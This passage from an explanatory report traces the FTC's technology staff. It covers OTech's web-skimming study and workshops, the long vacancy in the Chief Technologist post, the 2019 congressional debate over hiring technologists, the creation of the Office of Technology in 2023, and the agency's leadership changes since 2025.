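The researchers started with about 280,000 websites that used Magento, a popular program for running online shops, and scanned them for signs of an attack. They checked each likely site again just before using it, because its owner might have removed the malicious code. Between May and July 2018, they tried to buy something on 50 infected sites, using a different card for each. The purchases failed because 18 of the cards were empty and the other 32 held only $20, but the code could still copy the card details. They then watched the cards until March 2019. If someone tried to use one, the researchers could tell which shop had probably leaked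 it.

Rouge and colleagues compared the results with those from the cards in the paste-site study. They counted the time from the first posting.

| | Paste site | Infected shops |
|---|---|---|
| Cards exposed | 33 | 50 |
| Cards that thieves tried to use | 30 | 15 |
| Time until a card's first charge | 3–8 days | 16–240 days |
| Median time | 7 days | 91 days |
| Attempted charges | 402 | 45 |
| Total value | $12,736.33 | $1,342.91 |

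Competition among thieves probably explains this. Anyone can take data from a paste site, so a thief has to use it before others do or before the bank cancels the card. A thief who has secretly copied a card number can wait, which also makes it harder for a bank to work out which shop leaked the number and to protect its other customers.

The figure of 15 cards is a minimum because the gift cards generally did not show attempts to spend more than their balance, and some thieves may have waited until after the study ended to use the cards. The researchers found suspicious code on 49 of the 50 sites, and it was often similar to the code on sites whose cards thieves had used.

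OTech wrote to all 50 shops in September 2018, up to four months after it found the code. Real customers may have had their card details stolen in the meantime. Twelve shops replied. When the researchers checked again in February 2020, only one site still showed signs of skimming, but 22 others had different security weaknesses.

The long delay matters when the FTC has to show actual or likely injury in an unfairness case, because a month without misuse of the data does not prove that a breach was harmless. But OTech's figures do not show how large the eventual injury is, or whether the customer, the bank or the shop would have paid for it.

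### Voice cloning, algorithms and repairs

Samuel Levine, then the bureau's director, reviewed OTech's record in *Looking back*, a 2023 FTC blog post. He wrote that OTech had researched email, social media algorithms, voice cloning and ransomware, but he did not describe its findings on the last three.

In January 2020, OTech and the bureau's Division of Marketing Practices ran a public workshop on voice cloning. According to the FTC, researchers could by then produce a near-perfect copy of someone's voice from a recording of less than five seconds. Participants discussed how this could help people who had lost their voice, and how criminals could use it to impersonate someone a victim trusts. OTech's web page from June 2021 features the workshop but no study of social media algorithms, so it is hard to judge how far the office got with algorithmic transparency, one of the subjects it was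 founded to study.

In 2020 Min Hee Kim and other OTech staff gave phone numbers to leading online shops for two-factor authentication and watched for two months to see whether the shops used them for marketing. They received no marketing calls or messages, and found no sign in the web traffic that the shops had passed the numbers on. This gave the bureau a reason to look elsewhere. A 2021 study of three websites that offer small paid tasks found abuse, including jobs that might help spam get past email filters.

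OTech probably influenced policy most clearly on repairs. In July 2019 it held a workshop with the Division of Marketing Practices on how manufacturers make their products hard to fix, for example by gluing parts in place or withholding spare parts. The FTC used comments and research gathered for the workshop in a 2021 report to Congress, which found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for restricting repairs. Levine called OTech "instrumental" in the agency's later strategy on the right to repair.

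### Links with outside researchers

Jonathan Mayer's work on Google's cookies had shown in 2012 how much the FTC could gain from outsiders. OTech tried to make such help more regular by inviting researchers to email their papers to the agency. It offered no payment and warned that it might publish what they sent.

The FTC held its first PrivacyCon, a conference where researchers present work on privacy and security, in January 2016. Ramirez (2016), then the agency's chair, said in her opening remarks that the aim was to deepen the FTC's ties with academics and technologists and bring their research to policymakers. Before the 2017 conference, the FTC arranged for researchers to meet organizations that support privacy research.

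OTech staff also sought out researchers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, to learn about new work and explain what the agency wanted to know, according to the FTC's *Blog Posts Tagged with Office of Technology Research and Investigation (OTRI)*. Calandrino encouraged other computer scientists to take part in ConPro, a new workshop on technology and consumer protection, and later co-chaired it. The workshop took place alongside a leading academic computer security conference.

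These contacts also let outsiders examine OTech's own work. The studies of web skimming, phone numbers and paid tasks appeared at peer-reviewed events. In the web skimming paper, the researchers explained why they had posted their fake customers' information twice, which Salsburg had not mentioned when he presented the study in 2017.

### Judging an office with confidential cases

OTech's contribution to investigations is much harder to assess. It gave lawyers and investigators technical advice, practical help and training. Its web page lists "related enforcement", including cases against Turn, Pact and the people behind a bitcoin scheme, but does not explain what OTech contributed to any of them. Its staff may have found the decisive evidence in a case, checked someone else's findings or just answered a few questions.

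Levine's post is the fullest account of the office's value. He wrote that OTech had been "essential" to the bureau's work, and that the bureau's lawyers had learned enough about technology from OTech to investigate companies, build cases and challenge unlawful practices in court. He admitted that "the full story can't be told in detail". He was well placed to know it, but he ran the bureau that housed OTech and was writing to welcome the office that would take over its roles. He did not say how many cases OTech had worked on or name one that would have failed without it.

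Levine wrote that the long delay in the web-skimming study suggested that the injury from breaches "may be far greater than experts initially believed". Rouge and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the impact of web skimming might be larger than early signs suggest, and they did not compare their results with any expert estimate of the total harm. Readers can check Levine's claim about the study against the paper, but they have no comparable way to check what he wrote about the cases.

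## Vacancy, staff shortage and the move to the 2023 office

OTech went on publishing studies, but the chair had no technical adviser because nobody had replaced Neil Chilson as Chief Technologist. The FTC's *Organization Chart* for January 2020 lists the post as "Vacant", in the same box as the chairman, Joseph Simons, and his chief of staff. The next known holder arrived in June 2021, about three years after Chilson left. During that time the FTC was investigating Facebook over data from 87 million users that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the credit bureau Equifax over a breach that affected 148 million people.

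### Five technologists

In March 2019 two House Democrats, Frank Pallone and Jan Schakowsky, asked Simons what the FTC would do with an extra $50 million, $75 million or $100 million. They also raised the possibility that Congress would direct the agency to hire technologists (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2019).

Simons replied on 1 April that the FTC had 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security. The UK Information Commissioner's Office had about 500 employees and Ireland's data protection authority about 110, although Simons granted that their mandates differed somewhat from the FTC's. Those 40 employees had brought about 20 cases a year over the previous five years, according to The Hill's *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security*. Simons estimated that $50 million would pay for 160 more people and $100 million for 360.

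The FTC had only five full-time technologists. The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (2019) reported that Simons had asked for money to hire 10 to 15 more, who would do research and join case teams. Justin Brookman, a former policy director of OTech, told the newspaper that the existing technologists were "stretched" across several cases and that demand for them was growing because more cases had technical elements.

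Lack of money explains only part of the shortage. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's staff memo *Hearing on “Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission”* (2019) summarized the budget request that the FTC had made three weeks before Simons's letter. The agency asked for $6 million on top of its $306 million, for computer systems, its complaints database and expert witnesses in competition cases, but not for technologists. Yet Senate appropriators had already recommended that the Bureau of Consumer Protection add up to 10 technologists in the 2019 fiscal year, according to *Building Technical Expertise in the Federal Trade Commission* (2019), by the technology policy group Lincoln Network.

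Simons's estimate comes to about $310,000 per new employee. If technologists cost about the same, 15 would have cost less than $5 million a year, under 2% of the budget. The FTC could probably have found that money, but only by cutting other spending. Simons told Congress in May that more staff for privacy would probably mean fewer for work such as pursuing scams.

### Simons's case for outside experts

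All five commissioners appeared before Schakowsky's subcommittee on 8 May 2019. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce published the transcript as *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Schakowsky complained in her opening statement that Simons, unlike the chairs before him, had not appointed a Chief Technologist. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, later asked him why.

Simons answered that the post had struck him as badly designed because the Chief Technologist was attached to the chairman's office, with no staff and no direct link to the Bureau of Consumer Protection or the Bureau of Competition. He had considered creating a Bureau of Technology. But he said that OTech housed the five technologists and worked well with its own bureau, where people would have been "very upset" to lose it. The Chief Technologist title stayed on the organization chart, but Simons instead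 moved the staff position behind it to a new technology task force in the Bureau of Competition, which was to have a technology fellow.

His criticism of the post matched the experience of earlier holders. But his solution assigned the position to competition cases, while the members of Congress at the hearing were worried mainly about privacy. It also left the chair without an adviser who could follow the work of both bureaus.

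Luján asked whether more technologists working directly with the lawyers would help enforcement, and all five commissioners said yes. They disagreed about how much the agency should rely on permanent employees. Noah Phillips argued for outside experts, saying that a permanent employee knows one area of technology, whereas the same money could hire the right specialist for each case. Simons added that the in-house technologists helped to find these experts, did original research and taught the lawyers.

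Phillips had a point about breadth, since no group of five could cover everything from advertising code to payment security. But an agency needs some technical knowledge to choose an outside expert and judge the expert's work. It also has to notice a problem before it can hire anyone to examine it. Rebecca Slaughter told Luján that technologists can pick out issues that might not occur to a lawyer. She could hardly think of a case without a technological element, and pointed out that the FTC assigns an economist to every case. Luján also raised the concern that outside experts may have ties to the industry under investigation, and Phillips agreed that the agency had to avoid such conflicts.

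Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from California, then asked whether the FTC planned to hire technologists to work on bias in artificial intelligence. Simons said it had no specific plan without more resources. In the meantime, he said, existing technologists would talk to outside experts, hold conferences and help educate the staff. He cited one relevant case, against a background-screening company whose algorithms had wrongly linked people to criminal records. When McNerney asked what other harms from AI the agency was considering, Simons could not think of one. Rohit Chopra, another commissioner, suggested that algorithms might help online sellers fix prices.

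Simons kept asking for technologists. In testimony to Congress in September 2019, he listed them among the priorities for any new money, but warned that hiring would depend on how likely the funding was to continue (FTC, 2019).

### Rebuilding under Khan

Lina Khan became chair in June 2021 and quickly filled the vacant post. She named Erie Meyer Chief Technologist on 24 June, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Appoints Antitrust Chief*, which cited a memo seen by The Information. Meyer had been Chopra's technology adviser at the agency, and she followed him when he left to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). MeriTalk reported that the CFPB announced her as its chief technologist on 13 October. She had spent nearly three and a half years at the FTC, including less than four months as Chief Technologist.

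The post was not left vacant this time. Stephanie Nguyen, Meyer's deputy, became acting Chief Technologist the same month, and Khan made the appointment permanent on 3 October 2022, according to the FTC. Nguyen specialized in how people use digital products and had worked at the US Digital Service, a White House team that builds government technology. Her research included dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

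The agency had nine technologists in autumn 2021, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. The German data protection authorities had 99 technical specialists and the Irish authority had 28, according to figures Digiday took from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Maneesha Mithal, who ran the privacy division of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, and Daniel Kaufman, a former deputy director of the bureau, left for law firms around the same time as Meyer's departure.

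Jessica Rich, who had set up OTech when she was the bureau's director, told Digiday that money was only one obstacle to recruitment. Technology companies paid more, and the FTC had no career path for technologists, so even those who came eventually left. The work could also be lonely for the only technologist in a division, and hiring several at once would make the jobs more attractive.

Some technologists stayed. Lerone Banks joined the FTC in 2013 and was leading technical investigations in the privacy division in 2021. By his own account on LinkedIn, he worked on every significant technical matter in the bureau, including investigations of Apple, Amazon, Google and Equifax. His long service shows that the agency kept some technical experience when the post of Chief Technologist was empty.

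Because its budget was limited, the FTC also looked for specialists through a federal exchange program that let them work at the agency for up to two years while their existing employers paid them. This made recruitment cheaper but did not solve the earlier problem of short terms.

Khan announced an informal AI Strategy Group in the Office of Policy Planning on 19 November 2021, the date given in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). Three of its members came from the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. Meredith Whittaker became Khan's senior adviser on AI, Amba Kak became another senior adviser, and Sarah Myers West became an adviser. The fourth member, Olivier Sylvain, was a law professor at Fordham University and Khan's senior adviser on technology.

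The FTC said the group would work with the Chief Technologist and the agency's other technologists. Whittaker had long experience in the industry and had founded a research group at Google. Kak was trained in law and social science, and Myers West in communication. The group so gave Khan people who had thought hard about algorithmic bias, the subject on which Simons had no hiring plan. It did less to address the shortage of technologists to support individual cases, which Brookman had described in 2019.

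The Chief Technologist's public work also resumed. Tech@FTC, which had published nothing since April 2018, carried a warning in January 2022 about a security flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and a post in May about how companies should tell customers of a breach. In August, after Twitter's former head of security accused the company of major lapses, Fortune (2022) reported that the FTC's overall staffing had barely changed while the largest technology companies had become far more powerful.

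### The design of the Office of Technology

The FTC launched the Office of Technology, led by Nguyen, on 17 February 2023. The office's three jobs were to support investigations and court cases, advise on policy and research, and follow new technologies and market trends. In investigations, its staff would help choose methods, analyze the data and documents that companies handed over, and design remedies.

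| | Before 2023 | Office of Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Technologist | Adviser in the chair's office with no staff, as Simons described the post in 2019 | Head of an office with its own staff and resources |
| Reach | Separate technologists for consumer protection and competition | One team for the whole agency |
| Basis | Chief Technologist appointed by the chair; OTech set up inside one bureau | Vote of the Commission, 4–0 |
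| Technologists | Five in 2019; nine in 2021 | About 12 hires planned |
| Priority | Depended on the Chief Technologist; OTech combined research with casework | Investigations and court cases first |

The reporting line changed less than it might appear from the table. The chair still chose the Chief Technologist, as Khan had chosen Nguyen. But unlike Steven Bellovin in 2012, Nguyen had technologists to assign when she learned of a problem in the chair's office.

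A central team also made it easier to use the same expertise in consumer protection and competition cases. Nguyen told Marketplace that technologists would work across the two bureaus that handle these cases, which she described as "piloting" the team. In digital advertising, for example, the way a company collects data may deceive its users and also strengthen its position against competitors, so lawyers in both bureaus may need the same technical explanation.

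Lincoln Network had recommended nearly the opposite in 2019. It wanted new technologists spread across the three bureaus, close to the people who bring cases, because it saw the Chief Technologist as a strategic adviser with little involvement in individual cases. A central office risks losing touch with the lawyers. Nguyen's plan partly addressed this risk, since her staff would go wherever the agency needed them and keep working with technologists in the bureaus.

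The vote made the office somewhat more secure than the old post, which a chair could leave empty without asking anyone. The 4–0 vote also had support from outside the chair's party. But the office exists by the Commission's decision, and no law requires it. A later Commission could presumably reorganize it, and a chair who controls staff and spending could let it shrink.

Nguyen said about 12 hires would roughly double the number of in-house technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* (2023). That implies about a dozen technologists beforehand and a total in the low twenties. Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office* reported that the aim was to more than double the number. These were plans, and the earlier counts may not be strictly comparable with them. Simons said in 2019 that all five technologists worked in OTech, whereas Digiday's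 2021 count included technologists elsewhere in the agency.

Enforcement came first. In the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, Nguyen wrote that her staff might test a company's claims about an AI product or examine how an automated system for evaluating teachers affects their pay and jobs. They were already working with lawyers and data scientists on the sale of location data. They were also helping to shape orders that, for example, required companies to use phishing-resistant logins or to publish and follow a data deletion schedule. OTech had done such work for one bureau.

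### What the new office inherited

Nguyen wrote that people in the privacy division, OTech and the Technology Enforcement Division had made the launch possible. All three groups had supported casework, and the Technology Enforcement Division belonged to the bureau where Simons had put his task force. She also thanked former FTC technologists in general but did not single out the Chief Technologists as a model.

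Nguyen traced the office's origins to earlier FTC work and other agencies' technical teams, as well as to the FTC's own experience since 2010. In the 1930s, the FTC had set up a board to examine radio advertisements, including claims that a heating pad could cure rheumatism. Staff collected transcripts and product samples and asked other federal agencies for scientific opinions. She also cited technical teams at the CFPB, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice, and at regulators in eight other countries.

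The evidence about what happened to OTech is less direct. Samuel Levine wrote his review of OTech to welcome the office that would take over its roles. Nguyen wrote only of "uniting technologist efforts" and of continuing to work with technologists in the bureaus. So the new office took on OTech's work, but not every technologist necessarily moved there.

The office gave the Chief Technologist the staff and the links to the bureaus that Simons had complained were missing. Nguyen did not present it as an answer to his complaint, but a connection is plausible, because people who had heard the arguments of 2019 were close to the decision. Levine and Meyer had both advised Chopra, who agreed with Slaughter at the hearing that the FTC would benefit from more technologists on its cases. Nguyen also argued that the agency could not rely solely on hiring experts case by case, which was close to a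 direct reply to Phillips, whether or not she had him in mind.

Tejas Narechania of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology told Popular Science that another reason to prefer permanent staff was that the FTC, with its own experts, would not have to rely on the companies under scrutiny to explain their technology. The FTC had always faced this difficulty in deception cases.

BakerHostetler, the law firm that Kaufman had joined, argued that the office was no great change. This is largely right about the work, since FTC technologists had been supporting investigations, advising on policy and studying new products for more than a decade. The office also gave the agency no new legal powers, and a company under investigation would face the same tests under Section 5. The argument is weaker about the organization, because before 2023 no Chief Technologist had led a permanent staff that served both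 bureaus, and the FTC had never planned to hire so many technologists at once. Nguyen's later post for the FTC overstated the change by calling the office a first in the agency's 110-year history without mentioning OTech.

### The office since 2025

The office went through its first change of president in 2025. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, appointed Jake Denton as Chief Technologist that February. The post had stayed empty under Simons, whom President Trump appointed in his first term. When Denton was appointed, Nguyen had led the agency's technologists for about three years, including her time as acting chief, far longer than any of the first five Chief Technologists.

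Denton's time in charge was also short. In 2026 the FTC listed Ian Mason as acting chief, so the agency was again without a permanent Chief Technologist.

It is unclear how many technologists remain. The FTC dismissed some employees in early 2025, and its equal opportunity office shrank from six people to three, PYMNTS reported. Washington staff also learned they would move into the US Agency for International Development's former building. These reports concern the agency as a whole and do not show whether the Office of Technology lost staff or ever reached the size Nguyen had planned.
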